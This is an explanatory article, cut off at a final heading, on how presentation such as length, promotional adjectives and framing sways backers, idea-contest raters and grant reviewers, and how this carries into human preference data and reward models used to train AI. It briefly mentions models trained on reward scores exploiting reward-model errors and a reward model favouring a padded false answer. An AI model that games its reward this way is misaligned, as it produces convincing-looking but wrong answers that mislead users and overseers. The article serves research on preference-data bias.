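# How Presentation Sways Crowds That Judge Proposals, and What This Implies for Human Feedback on AI

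## How crowds judge proposals and how people's ratings train AI

A presentation effect is a change in someone's judgment of a proposal caused by its *presentation* while its *substance* stays the same. Substance is the idea, plan, facts and reasoning in the text, and presentation is how the writer conveys them, including length, wording, tone, formatting, polish and framing. Researchers have looked for such effects among people who back crowdfunding campaigns, rate ideas in product contests and review grant applications. All of them decide largely from a written description of something that does not exist yet. This research matters for artificial intelligence because developers train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, and those people also judge texts whose substance they often cannot check.

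In *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, Kornish and Jones (2021) wrote longer versions of 29 student ideas. One student had proposed a durable plastic box, as big as a large cardboard one, with slots for shelves that divide the inside so that fragile things can go in with everything else. The rewrite expanded this from 239 to 403 characters by repeating that the box is plastic and therefore durable, that it is pretty large, and that separate compartments keep fragile items in place. Six people who saw the original and longer versions of the ideas side by side rated the difference, on average, between none and small. Yet raters who saw only one version of each idea gave the longer ones slightly higher marks for creativity.

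### Who decides, and from what

On a crowdfunding site such as Kickstarter, someone with a project posts a page with a description, pictures and usually a video, and asks strangers for money to carry it out. Backers pledge their own money, mostly in small sums, and usually expect the product in return. Visitors can stop reading at any point, and those who continue have no prototype to try and little reason to spend long checking a claim about battery life before pledging forty dollars. They can also see how much other people have pledged, so the total a campaign raises reflects their reactions to earlier pledges as well as to the page.

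Judging an idea contest is less demanding. A company or website invites product ideas, receives hundreds, and needs a quick way to find the few that deserve more work. The texts are short and very uneven. Kornish and Jones studied a set of 248 cake frosting ideas in which the average description had 125 characters and one read only "Cookie dough". In a set of 100 household products from Quirky, a site where a community develops inventions, the average was 745 characters. Raters in this research are mostly paid online workers who will never buy or build the product and who rate one idea after another. Kornish and Jones limited their experimental sets to 29 ideas partly because they had found that more people fail attention checks when the list gets close to 50.

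Grant review uses a few experts instead of a crowd, so it shows what difference knowledge and time make. A funding agency sends an application of many pages to researchers who know the field. They spend hours reading it, write an assessment and give scores, and at many agencies a panel then meets to argue about the ranking. If length or tone swayed only hurried amateurs, developers of AI could solve their problem by hiring specialists and paying them to read slowly. They already do some of this. Professional workforces now produce much of the preference data for leading models, and developers have to book weeks ahead for people who can judge mathematics or code.

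Grant reviewers do not risk their own money either. Like backers and contest raters, they judge a promise from a document written by someone who wants their approval. An AI answer is often easier to check than a promise because its facts are already true or false, but a person comparing two answers about tax law or leaf pigments may lack both the knowledge and the time to check them.

### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

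The standard way to use such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest version November 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect preference data, which show which of two or more answers a person preferred, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

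A rater types or reads a request, sees two answers, and marks a choice on a scale, for instance five points from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale in an early project, which has no midpoint. As Lambert notes, they still reduced each mark to a win or loss before training the reward model on it. The training data therefore records which answer won but not why. The winning answer may still be wrong, because the rater only had to find it better than the other one. Lambert says one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and describes a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, as small.

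To turn wins and losses into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If the two scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change these chances. A reward model takes a request and an answer and returns such a score. Training adjusts the model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

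In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to favour answers that score well. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from its starting point, because a model trained only to raise the score ends up exploiting the reward model's errors. No person needs to read the answers at this stage, so the reward model applies the raters' habits, good and bad, to far more text than the raters saw.

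Public leaderboards use the same kind of choice to rank models. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor asks a question, gets answers from two models and votes for one or declares a tie. A Bradley-Terry calculation can turn these votes into one score per model rather than one per answer. Arena also offers a version with "style control", which estimates the influence of length and formatting separately. Arena votes are also used to train AI models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained its reward model partly on a subset of roughly 140,000 published Arena votes, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same data mixture.

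### How much training still rests on human preferences

RLHF was central to the standard training method when ChatGPT came out in 2022, but it no longer is. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, distinguishes rewards that a program can compute from rewards that a model has to learn. A program can check whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. It gives the same score every time and takes almost no computation, while a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that training can exploit. Computable rewards have become the method of choice for teaching models to reason, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). Developers have begun to extend the approach to tasks whose answers are harder to check by having an AI judge score each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

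Several developers have published training recipes that show how they now use human preferences. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from April, the main stage is training on checkable tasks, and RLHF follows as a separate stage to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. NVIDIA's next version, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), mixes the two from the start. For the larger model, Super, the engineers also trained several specialist models and used them as teachers for a single final model. The chat teacher, which learned mainly through RLHF and partly from newly collected preference data, handled 20% of the prompts in the first round of this teaching and 30% in the second. The second round aimed to improve vision and chat quality, including in the sort of comparison that Arena runs. These percentages do not measure how much of the finished model's behaviour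 comes from human taste.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) dropped the conventional reward model. For tasks that are hard to check, the language model itself judges answers using rubrics, and DeepSeek reports needing only a minimal set of human annotations. *Rufus-Air* (2026) kept RLHF but used an existing open reward model instead of buying new human labels. This approach saves money but still relies on earlier human judgments, since such a model has to learn from somebody's recorded preferences.

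Cost explains much of the shift from human ratings to AI feedback, since a judgment from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert adds that the substitution only worked once models reached roughly GPT-4's ability, because earlier ones were not reliable enough. Lambert does not think AI feedback has replaced human data, however, and observes that many companies treat their human data as a major advantage over competitors. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human preference data has much noise and little bias, and AI feedback the reverse. "Little bias" probably means less bias than AI feedback, because the same book lists verbosity and formatting habits among the things that creep into human ratings.

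It is unknown how training for the leading closed models is divided between human and AI preferences. The open recipes suggest that human preferences are now a minority of what goes into training, and that developers use them mostly for open-ended conversation, where no program can grade the answer. Presentation can also matter most there, whereas a friendly introduction doesn't affect whether code passes its tests.

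### Why a record of ratings cannot settle the matter

Kornish and Jones found that longer ideas tended to get higher creativity ratings in all nine sets of ideas they examined. Raters may have mistaken length for quality, or people with better ideas may have had more to write down. Kornish and Jones wrote that they could not determine which explanation was right from data on each idea's length and average rating.

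A small model makes the difficulty exact. Let

judged score = quality + d × presentation + noise.

Here d is the presentation effect: how much the score rises when presentation goes up by one unit and quality stays put. Now let quality itself go along with presentation at a rate r:

quality = baseline + r × presentation + the rest of quality,

where "the rest" has no connection with presentation. Putting the second line into the first gives

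judged score = baseline + (d + r) × presentation + the rest of quality + noise.

A simple regression of scores on presentation therefore gives d + r rather than d alone. The rate r does not necessarily mean that adding words improves an idea. A student who has thought about a box for a week may have more to say about it than one who has thought about it for a minute.

In an example without noise, four proposals with 0, 100, 200 and 300 extra words have recorded scores of 4, 5.5, 7 and 8.5. The slope is therefore 1.5 points per hundred words. Each of the last four columns of the table gives a set of true qualities that would produce exactly these scores.

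| Extra words (hundreds) | Recorded score | Quality if d = 0.5, r = 1 | Quality if d = 1.5, r = 0 | Quality if d = 0, r = 1.5 | Quality if d = −0.5, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 7 | 4 | 8.5 | 10 |

If d = 1.5 and r = 0, all four ideas are equally good and the raters have rewarded padding. They have judged perfectly if d = 0 and r = 1.5. In the last column, the raters dislike long texts, but the long texts still score higher because they describe much better ideas. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, since even a million proposals would only give a very precise estimate of 1.5.

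Economists would call length a *signal* when r is above zero, because it carries information that good proposers produce more easily than poor ones. Psychologists would call it a *heuristic cue* when raters use it as a shortcut to quality. Length can be both, and a hurried rater who relies on it may do quite well on average.

One solution is to reword the same text. A researcher could add two hundred words that contain nothing new to the shortest proposal, then show the two versions to different people. The score stays at 4 if d is zero, rises by 1 point if d is 0.5, and rises by 3 points if d is 1.5. Kornish and Jones used this approach with their student ideas. Each rater saw all 29 ideas in a mix of versions, but only one version of each idea.

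It is hard to change a proposal's presentation without also changing its content. Kornish and Jones wrote a third description of the plastic box, also 403 characters long, that adds removable pads and a handle with a shaped grip. These are features of the product, so people have a reason to rate that box more highly. The same problem arises with AI answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) build counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one text that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. Their example for length starts with a sentence saying that exercise helps the heart and muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also mentions jogging, thirty minutes a day and cortisol, so it adds information as well as words. Their example for formatting isolates presentation better, because it gives nearly the same three benefits once in a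 sentence and once as a numbered list.

Researchers can also get r directly if they later learn how good each project was, by regressing that outcome on presentation. In the table's first case, the outcome rises by 1 point per hundred words and the ratings rise by 1.5, so d is the difference, 0.5. The outcome must track quality on a scale comparable to the ratings, and presentation must not have influenced it. Both conditions are hard to meet for proposals. Rejected projects often have no outcome to measure, the money helps accepted projects succeed, and a founder who writes a persuasive pitch may also write persuasive advertisements. For AI answers, the outcome can be as simple as whether the answer was correct.

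Almost the same problem arises when raters compare pairs of answers. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two scores becomes the gap in quality plus d times the gap in presentation. With d = 0.5, an answer one unit longer than an equally good rival wins 62% of the time. If quality also tends to rise by r = 1 point per unit of length, a typical answer that is one unit longer wins 82% of the time. A reward model given only length would learn to add the full 1.5 points per unit, even for padding, which human raters would reward with only half a point. Real reward models process the whole text and can detect some of the quality directly, so their error should be smaller, but the data don't show how much of the effect of length comes from r and how much from d.

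Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, similarly describe ordinary reward scores as a total effect that combines content and style. They show two answers to the question of why leaves change colour. The long one, with bold type and a cheerful opening, attributes it to an autumn hormone that does not exist. The short one correctly explains that chlorophyll fades and other pigments show through. One widely used reward model scored the false answer −3.0312 and the true one −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those scores imply only a 50.4% chance that the false answer is preferred. But developers who use a reward model to label training pairs often treat the higher-scoring answer as the one to imitate, which here would be the false one.

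### When presentation is a fault in the data

Even a perfect measurement of d would leave a question open, because clear writing can be a real merit. Someone following a recipe will find numbered steps more useful than a paragraph, and would say so if asked. A clearly written grant proposal helps a reviewer find the weak step in the plan. Some people would go further and count presentation in general as part of an answer's quality.

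*Contamination* is narrower than the presentation effect. It is the part of a recorded preference that presentation caused and that the rater would not endorse after learning the substance. The person who picked the numbered recipe still wants the numbered recipe, so that choice is not contaminated, even if the formatting caused it. A voter who picked the autumn hormone because it looked thorough would presumably take the vote back on learning that there is no such hormone. The plastic box case depends on what the rater thought they were judging. If it was how well the student had explained the box, they might defend a higher mark for the longer description even after learning that it was the same box, but it is hard to see why they would if they were judging how creative the box is.

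The size of d is therefore a rough upper limit on contamination, which is smaller than d wherever readers have good reason to like what they were shown. Measuring the difference would require going back to raters with the facts and asking whether they stand by their choice. Ordinary preference data doesn't include their answers to that question.

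## What funding and contest records show about wording

Most research on the wording of proposals uses decisions that people had already made. A researcher collects thousands of pitches or applications, counts certain words in them and checks whether the successful ones contain more. The people who made these decisions were giving real money and did not know that anyone would study their choices, which is hard to arrange in an experiment. But good projects may also come with good wording, so these records combine the effect of wording with the effect of project quality. This problem is much worse in some studies than in others, and a few of the patterns they report are hard to explain by better projects alone.

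### Phrases on Kickstarter pages

Mitra and Gilbert, in *The Language that Gets People to Give* (2014), studied 45,810 Kickstarter projects launched by June 2012. Kickstarter pays out only if pledges reach the creator's goal, and 51.5% of these projects reached theirs. Mitra and Gilbert copied the text of each project's main page, including the list of rewards for backers, and split it into about 9 million different phrases of one to three words. They kept the roughly 20,000 phrases that occurred at least fifty times and in all thirteen of the site's categories, to exclude phrases like "game credits" that could just identify a project as a video game.

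Their model was a logistic regression, which adds up a project's weighted features and turns the total into a probability of success, much as the Bradley-Terry formula does with the gap between two scores. They first gave it 59 variables other than the phrases, such as the funding goal, campaign length, category and whether the page had a video. This version was wrong about 17% of the time, compared with 48.5% for guessing the same result for every project. With the phrases added, the error fell to 2.4%, measured on projects not used to fit the model.

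Mitra and Gilbert also write that language accounts for 58.56% of the variance around success. They base this figure on deviance, a measure of how badly a model's probabilities fit what happened. Deviance was 63,463 with no predictors, 37,526 with the 59 variables, and 363 with the phrases as well. Adding the phrases therefore reduced deviance by 37,162, which is 58.56% of the starting value. This percentage measures how much the phrases improved the model's fit, not how many backers would have decided differently if the creator had reworded the page.

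An error of 2.4% is suspiciously low for predicting whether campaigns will be funded. One likely reason is that creators can edit a page while pledges come in, and Mitra and Gilbert copied the pages in August 2012, after the campaigns had ended. Some phrases that predicted success described pledges already made. "Has pledged" was among the strongest predictors. In one example from the paper, the creator thanks everyone who has pledged so far and announces that the project has reached the 50% mark. "We are fully", probably often followed by "funded", was another good sign. Mitra and Gilbert ignored the separate update pages to limit the problem, but they could not recover the text as it stood on the first day.

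Other phrases describe what the backer gets. "Also receive two" predicted success, and Mitra and Gilbert connect it with reciprocity, the tendency to return a favour. The pitch they quote offers two "vip tickets to the premiere screening", and someone who pledges more to get the tickets is responding to substance. "Not been able" predicted failure. One filmmaker used it to explain that the film was unfinished because no editor would stay with it, a problem that better wording would not have fixed. "Even a dollar", which also predicted failure, looks more like a matter of presentation, because creators could seek money for the same film with or without pleading. But creators who plead may also tend to have weaker films. Mitra and Gilbert had no clear explanation for why "cats" predicted success, beyond cats' popularity online.

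They state that they cannot make causal claims, and suggest that the language may only reflect other causes of success. *How to Ask for a Favor* (2014) removes one such cause by looking only at requests that offer the giver nothing in return, so attractive rewards cannot explain why some succeed. The requests still differ in substance as well as phrasing, because people need different things for different reasons.

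### Personal style and good causes

Parhankangas and Renko (2017), in *Linguistic style and crowdfunding success among social and commercial entrepreneurs*, compared social and commercial founders in 656 Kickstarter campaigns. A style that made the campaign and its founders easier to understand and relate to was associated with success for social ventures, but hardly mattered for commercial ones. They argue that people already know what to expect from a business selling a product, while social entrepreneurs belong to a newer and vaguer category and have to make up for that with style. In *Manual of Style for Crowdfunding; Expert on Pitch Success Secrets*, a Newswise press notice about the research, Parhankangas advises social founders to share personal experiences and to ask questions as well as make statements.

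Style had almost no association with success in commercial campaigns, which suggests that something about the audience matters. If the only explanation were that capable founders both write better and run better projects, style should go with success there too. But style may also reveal different things in the two kinds of campaign. A founder who grew up poor has a personal story to tell about a food bank and may also know more about how to run one, while a founder selling a phone case has less to tell. The 656 campaigns cannot show whether backers liked how the story was told or trusted the experience behind it.

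A pitch can also appeal to a social or environmental cause. In *How Pro-social Framing Affects the Success of Crowdfunding Projects*, Defazio, Franzoni and Rossi-Lamastra (2020) studied 8,631 technology and design projects launched on Kickstarter between July 2016 and June 2017. They compiled 532 terms that express concern for other people and 180 that express concern for the environment, then used software to score how heavily each project description relied on them. About 62% of the descriptions contained at least one such term. Defazio and colleagues divided those projects into four groups of about equal size and compared them with the projects whose descriptions had none.

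| Pro-social wording | Change in chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of projects that use it | +2.3 points |
| Second quarter | No clear difference |
| Third quarter | −3.4 points |
| Highest quarter | −5.9 points |
| Any in the title or the short blurb | −4.7 points |

The last row comes from a separate calculation that compares projects with and without such words in the title or blurb. About 30% of all the projects succeeded, so a loss of five or six percentage points is substantial. The beneficial level, which Defazio and colleagues call moderate, was actually low, and the evidence for the benefit is weak. When they divided the projects into ten groups instead of four, only the second-lowest group did clearly better than projects without any pro-social terms. Across all levels, projects with more pro-social wording succeeded less often on average.

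They explain the penalty by arguing that gadget buyers also want to know what the gadget does, and heavy talk of social benefit omits or hides this. Two of the four crowdfunding platform managers they interviewed already advised creators against too much of such talk. The penalty faded when many projects in the same category competed for attention, perhaps because a good cause then helped a project stand out.

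A count of environmental words depends on a project's subject as well as its framing. One page in the sample, for a project called CO2AltDelete, describes greenhouse gas emissions as one of the biggest problems in the world. Its creator could hardly have removed those words without hiding what the project was about. Backers who browse for gadgets may be less interested in climate projects, however lightly the page mentions the climate. Defazio and colleagues accounted for the funding goal, the length of the text and whether Kickstarter's staff had recommended the project. Pro-social wording was almost unrelated to staff recommendations, which is some evidence that projects with such wording were not just worse. But the staff had recommended only 9% of projects, so their recommendations are a coarse measure of quality.

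### Promotional words in grant applications

Grant researchers have a cleaner measure of presentation, a list of 139 promotional adjectives that includes "novel", "robust", "vital" and "groundbreaking". Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) drew up the list in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, using 901,717 summaries of projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They took the adjectives that had become significantly more or less common between 1985 and 2020 and read them in context. They counted an adjective as promotional if the writer could have deleted it or chosen a neutral one without changing the information in the sentence, which is close to the definition of presentation.

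The share of summaries with at least one of these words rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. "Sustainable" occurred once in 1985 and was about 250 times as common by 2020. NIH asks its reviewers to score a project's significance and innovation, so applicants have a clear reason to use such words. But Millar and colleagues had no rejected applications, so they could not tell whether the words helped anyone or whether successful and unsuccessful applicants had both come to use them more. The list also includes words that can state a fact, such as "first", "largest" and "international", because a word qualified if more than 30% of its uses were promotional.

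*Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) covers rejected applications as well as funded ones. It analyzes the full text of 13,520 applications made to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, from 2015 to 2022, along with 2,649 applications to NIH and 561 to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The NIH and NSF applications all came from a single research university. In a typical application, about one word in every hundred was on the list of promotional words, and successful applications contained more of these words than rejected ones. Applicants used them more densely in the first and last 500 words.

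That remained true after Peng and colleagues took account of the applicant's earlier publications, citations and grant applications, their age and gender, the amount requested, the length and readability of the text, and the year and funding programme. For the Novo Nordisk Foundation, their logistic regression has this form:

ln(odds of funding) = 37.7 × (share of promotional words) + the contribution of everything else.

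The odds are the chance of funding divided by the chance of rejection. The share is a fraction between 0 and 1, so an increase of one percentage point adds 37.7 × 0.01 = 0.377 to the logarithm of the odds. This multiplies the odds by e^0.377, or about 1.46, which is the 46% increase that Peng and colleagues report.

An application with the median share of promotional words, 1%, had an estimated 14.8% chance of success, or odds of 0.148 / 0.852 = 0.174. Multiplying those odds by 1.46 for one extra percentage point gives 0.253, a chance of about 20%. In a Novo Nordisk application of average length, 2,859 words, that extra point is about 29 more promotional words. Peng and colleagues also report that the chance nearly doubled, from 11% to 21%, between applications with almost no promotional words and those with about 2%. The coefficient for the NIH and NSF applications was 29.5, or 34% higher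 odds per percentage point.

The association is fairly robust. It held when Peng and colleagues counted each promotional word only once per application, and when they randomly ignored up to a fifth of the words in case some had a neutral meaning. But this does not show that an applicant who adds 29 adjectives will gain five points. People with exciting results have more reason to write "unprecedented", and the regression does not measure how exciting the results are.

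Peng and colleagues favour a version of this explanation, in which promotional words are a signal that helps reviewers recognise good ideas. They offer two pieces of evidence. First, applications with more promotional words tended to score higher on novelty, which meant citing journals that other authors rarely cite together. Each extra percentage point of promotional words went with 1.4 more points of novelty, on a scale where the median application scored about 8. Second, successful applicants who had used more promotional words tended to publish their later papers in journals with higher impact factors, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles. The average impact factor was about 6.9 when the application had 1% promotional words and 8.6 when it had 2%.

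The first result cannot explain the funding decisions, because measured novelty was not related to funding. Applications with unusual pairs of journals in their references did no better than others. That is a narrow measure of novelty, though, and the promotional words may have tracked some other merit that reviewers could see. The journal result fits that possibility, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Scientists who use words like "pivotal" and "robust" in grant applications may also use them in their papers, and the wording may sway journal editors too.

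To get closer to causal evidence, Peng and colleagues replaced the promotional words in the applications with neutral synonyms. For example, "a revolutionary innovation" became "a different innovation", and "an imperative need" became "a necessary need". They then measured the change in tone with SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text. They had trained it further on about 1,000 sentences that three people had labelled as positive, neutral or negative. With all the promotional words replaced, about nine in ten of the NIH and NSF applications scored as less positive.

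No reviewer read the altered applications, so the result shows only that the software gives sentences with flattering adjectives a higher positive score, as expected. One of Peng and colleagues' own checks also casts doubt on the score as a stand-in for reviewers. Positive sentiment predicted funding when used alone, but not once they included the share of promotional words, so this measure of sentiment does not seem to capture whatever connects those words with funding. They acknowledge that the software is only a proxy for human reactions and call for direct tests.

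### Who uses these words

The regression might still reflect some difference between people who write "groundbreaking" and those who do not. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu et al., 2024) examined 9,096 biomedical applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation and 2,439 to NIH. Promotional words made up 1.2% of the text for younger applicants and 0.8% for the oldest. The share was 1.0% for men and 0.9% for women, and 1.1% for people who asked for the largest sums and 0.9% for those who asked for the smallest.

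They also found that applications with more promotional language had about 1.5 times the odds of funding at both funders. Their data appear to overlap heavily with those of Peng and colleagues, so this result should not count as independent confirmation. The age difference is more useful, because if promotional language were merely a mark of established scientists, who win grants anyway, the oldest applicants should have used the most. Neither study measured confidence, good mentoring or help from a university grants office, any of which could still produce both the promotional language and a better plan.

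The difference between men and women is too small to matter much, since with the coefficient of 37.7, a tenth of a percentage point raises the odds by only about 4%. Other kinds of wording may matter more. *Is Blinded Review Enough?* (Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, 2019) examines research proposals submitted to the Gates Foundation from 2008 to 2017, which reviewers scored without knowing who had applied. Women still received significantly lower scores, and neither their earlier achievements nor their choice of topic explained the gap.

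Kolev and colleagues found that the wording of titles and descriptions largely explained the gap between men's and women's scores. They distinguish narrow words, which are common in some topics and rare in others, from broad words, which occur at similar rates in all topics. Women used more narrow words and fewer broad ones than men did, and reviewers gave higher scores to broad wording. When the researchers controlled for the text, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

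Because the reviewers saw no names, they could not have marked down a proposal just for having a woman's name on it, an explanation that most grant records leave open. But hiding names does not separate broad wording from a broad project. A plan to test one vaccine in one district needs narrow words, while a plan for a new way to deliver vaccines anywhere needs broad ones, even though both are about vaccines. Reviewers may have liked how the second kind sounded or thought it would help more people.

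### Length and complexity

Length is easier to measure than any of these features, and its relation to success varies by setting. Defazio and colleagues found that Kickstarter projects with descriptions about two and a half times as long had slightly more than double the odds of reaching their goal. Peng and colleagues found that the length and readability of grant applications had little or no relation to funding. One possible reason for the difference is grant reviewers' expertise. Another is that funders usually set page limits and most applicants fill them, so length is a weaker sign of effort than it is on Kickstarter.

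Simple wording does not seem to be a general advantage either. *Speaking the same language*, an analysis of phrases in more than 21,000 Kickstarter film projects, links words of lower cognitive complexity with failure. Psychologists usually infer cognitive complexity from words that draw distinctions or connect ideas. Even a short sentence can contain many of these, so cognitive complexity is not quite the same as reading difficulty. A creator who has worked out how to make the film has more distinctions to draw, so the simpler pages may have belonged to vaguer projects.

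A contest at Novozymes, a Danish biotechnology company, allows a comparison of a crowd with a committee. The company invited research and development staff to submit ideas for new enzyme-based products and to trade shares in them with play money over twelve working days, and 109 people took part. An idea's closing price served as the crowd's judgment. The ten most valuable ideas went straight to senior management, and a committee of seven managers then picked fifteen more from the rest. In *How Preference Markets Assist New Product Idea Screening*, Lauto and Valentin (2016) analysed 201 of the proposals left to the committee, so the analysis excludes the crowd's ten favourites.

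The crowd paid more for longer descriptions. An additional hundred words was associated with a price about 420 play dollars higher, compared with a median closing price of 1,770. Lauto and Valentin conclude that the crowd liked informative descriptions but penalised proposals that were too long and complex. In their figures, however, long descriptions were penalised only when they also came with web links or attached documents. At 348 words, longer than about nine in ten of the descriptions, an attachment was associated with a price about 1,400 lower, while at 64 words it was associated with a price about 1,500 higher. They suggest that the traders could not cope with so much information, which is plausible, but only five of the descriptions longer than 241 words had an attachment, so a few poor ideas could have produced the result.

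The committee seems to have paid more attention to the inventor. It was more likely to pick ideas from people with patents, long service at the company or earlier entries in its internal database of ideas, and less likely to pick ideas from authors of scientific articles. Length made no detectable difference. The 14 picks included in the analysis averaged 208 words and the other ideas 188, but with so few picks, a modest preference for longer texts could easily go undetected.

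Longer descriptions may again reflect more thought. Market prices are also harder to interpret than simple ratings, because traders could see current prices and each other's comments, and the company gave awards to those whose portfolios were worth most at the end. A trader could therefore do well by buying a thorough-looking proposal that colleagues would want, regardless of the trader's own opinion of the enzyme.

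## Experiments that reword the same proposal

Rewording a proposal doesn't change the project's quality, so a consistent difference between the scores of two versions measures d, the presentation effect, separately from r, the link between presentation and quality. This requires researchers to change only the wording, which some have done better than others.

### What psychology predicts

Persuasion researchers distinguish between people who weigh the arguments for a claim and people who rely on shortcuts. Kornish and Jones describe a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which people with little stake in the topic agreed more when given a list of six arguments than a list of three. Chaiken and Maheswaran later used the term "heuristic processing" for forming opinions without examining the arguments. If length is such a shortcut, it should help a proposal most with raters who are hurried,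 tired or indifferent, and hardly affect experts who read with care.

Research on processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a text, suggests that easy texts tend to feel familiar and that readers tend to like and believe them more. A text that takes effort feels less familiar, which should hurt a founder asking for trust but could help a student trying to seem original.

Readers may also assume that a writer had a reason for including every detail. Carpenter, Glazer and Nakamoto argued in 1994 that a shopper who hears about a special way of flaking coffee crystals will wonder why the company would develop and advertise it if it made no difference to the coffee. On this view, irrelevant words can raise even an attentive reader's rating, because the reader treats them as information.

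Framing means presenting the same facts in a way that favours one conclusion, as when a researcher sums up a disappointing trial by its one encouraging result. Readers will probably lean towards that conclusion, at least until they notice that someone is trying to persuade them.

### Padding a product idea

Across their nine sets of ideas, Kornish and Jones found an average correlation of 0.34 between the length of a description and its creativity rating, so length accounted for about 12% of the variation in the ratings. The correlation between length and purchase intent, or how likely people said they were to buy the product, was only 0.14.

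Kornish and Jones's first experiment tested three versions of the plastic box and of each of the 28 other student ideas: the original, a padded version, and one with unsurprising details added. About fifty online workers rated each version. They later repeated the comparison of the original and padded versions. They also ran an experiment with 29 different ideas and much bigger changes. They lengthened each idea with repetition, examples of use and optional features, and separately cut it to about 30 characters, leaving little more than the product's name and what set it apart.

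| Change to the original description | Length compared with original | Creativity | Purchase intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 1.4 to 2.3 times | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| Unsurprising details | 1.4 to 2.3 times | +0.17 | 0.00 |
| Padding, repeat experiment | 1.4 to 2.3 times | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| Repetition, uses and options | 2.0 to 4.8 times | +0.17 | +0.14 |
| Cut to a few words | 0.12 to 0.24 times | −0.59 | −0.19 |

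Padding alone raised creativity ratings by more than half as much as new details did, and the difference between the padded and detailed versions could be due to chance (p = 0.23). The effect of padding was barely statistically significant in the first experiment (p = 0.04), but it was nearly the same size in the repeat (p = 0.02), so it is probably real, though small. In the experiment with bigger changes, the original ideas averaged 3.30 for creativity, the longer ones 3.47 and the shortest 2.70.

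Most of that range lies between the original and shortest versions, and this difference should not count as a presentation effect, because raters can't tell how a product works from a description cut to a few words. The longer versions in the same experiment are also ambiguous, because someone who reads about another use for a bottle opener has a reason to want it more. This may be why purchase intent rose there and stayed flat when Kornish and Jones added only padding. But the first experiment could not have detected a very small change in purchase intent, because its margin of error was about 0.12 points in either direction, which is larger than the effect of padding on creativity.

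These results allow a rough estimate of how much of the pattern in the records comes from presentation. Among the cake frosting ideas, each additional hundred characters went with about 0.13 more points of creativity, which corresponds to d + r. Padding the plastic box description added 164 characters. If that was typical of the 29 ideas, padding raised creativity by about 0.06 points per hundred characters, which corresponds to d. Presentation would then account for roughly half of the slope, and better or fuller ideas for the rest. The comparison is loose, since the student ideas were not about frosting and probably started out longer. In most of the nine sets, extra length also brought less benefit as descriptions grew.

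Another possibility was that longer descriptions simply contain a more typical mixture of words. Toubia and Netzer found in 2017 that people rate an idea as more creative when its words have a typical balance of close and distant associations with each other. Longer texts tend to come nearer to this balance, while a two-word idea such as "Cookie dough" cannot, because it contains only one pair of words. To separate the two effects, Kornish and Jones wrote four versions of each of 25 health app ideas, combining short or long descriptions with more or less typical word associations. An increase of one standard deviation in length raised creativity ratings by 0.14 points. The effect of typical wording was about a quarter as large and could have been due to chance.

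#### Why longer ideas seem more creative

In the repeat experiment, people also rated how complex each idea was and how easy its description was to read. They rated the padded ideas slightly more complex and slightly harder to read, by 1.25 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Using a mediation analysis, Kornish and Jones found that the ideas whose complexity ratings rose most with padding were also those whose creativity ratings rose most. After they accounted for complexity, length had no clear remaining effect on creativity ratings.

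Reading difficulty by itself had no clear effect on creativity ratings. The data better fit a longer path, in which extra words make the description harder to read, this makes the idea seem more complex, and people take complexity as a sign of creativity. But the estimate for the whole path barely excludes zero and comes from only 58 descriptions. The same people answered all the questions, so someone impressed by an idea may have marked it as both complex and creative. Kornish and Jones acknowledge that this kind of analysis does not prove cause and effect.

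Reading difficulty helps explain why padding had so little effect on purchase intent. People said they were less willing to buy products whose descriptions were harder to read. A longer description might make a product sound more useful, but the effort of reading it would offset some of that benefit.

Kornish and Jones had expected inattention to play a large part in the length effect, and tested this in three ways. The effect was about as strong among raters who took longer as among those who hurried, it did not grow as people worked through the list, and it was about as strong among people who rated nine ideas as among those who rated 29. A larger sample might reveal some difference, but these results fit poorly with the idea that length is mainly a shortcut for inattentive raters. Kornish and Jones prefer the explanation that readers give meaning to added words when comparing ideas. In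 line with this, the correlation between length and creativity almost disappeared in the frosting set when each rater saw only ideas of similar length.

### Long words and disclosures about AI

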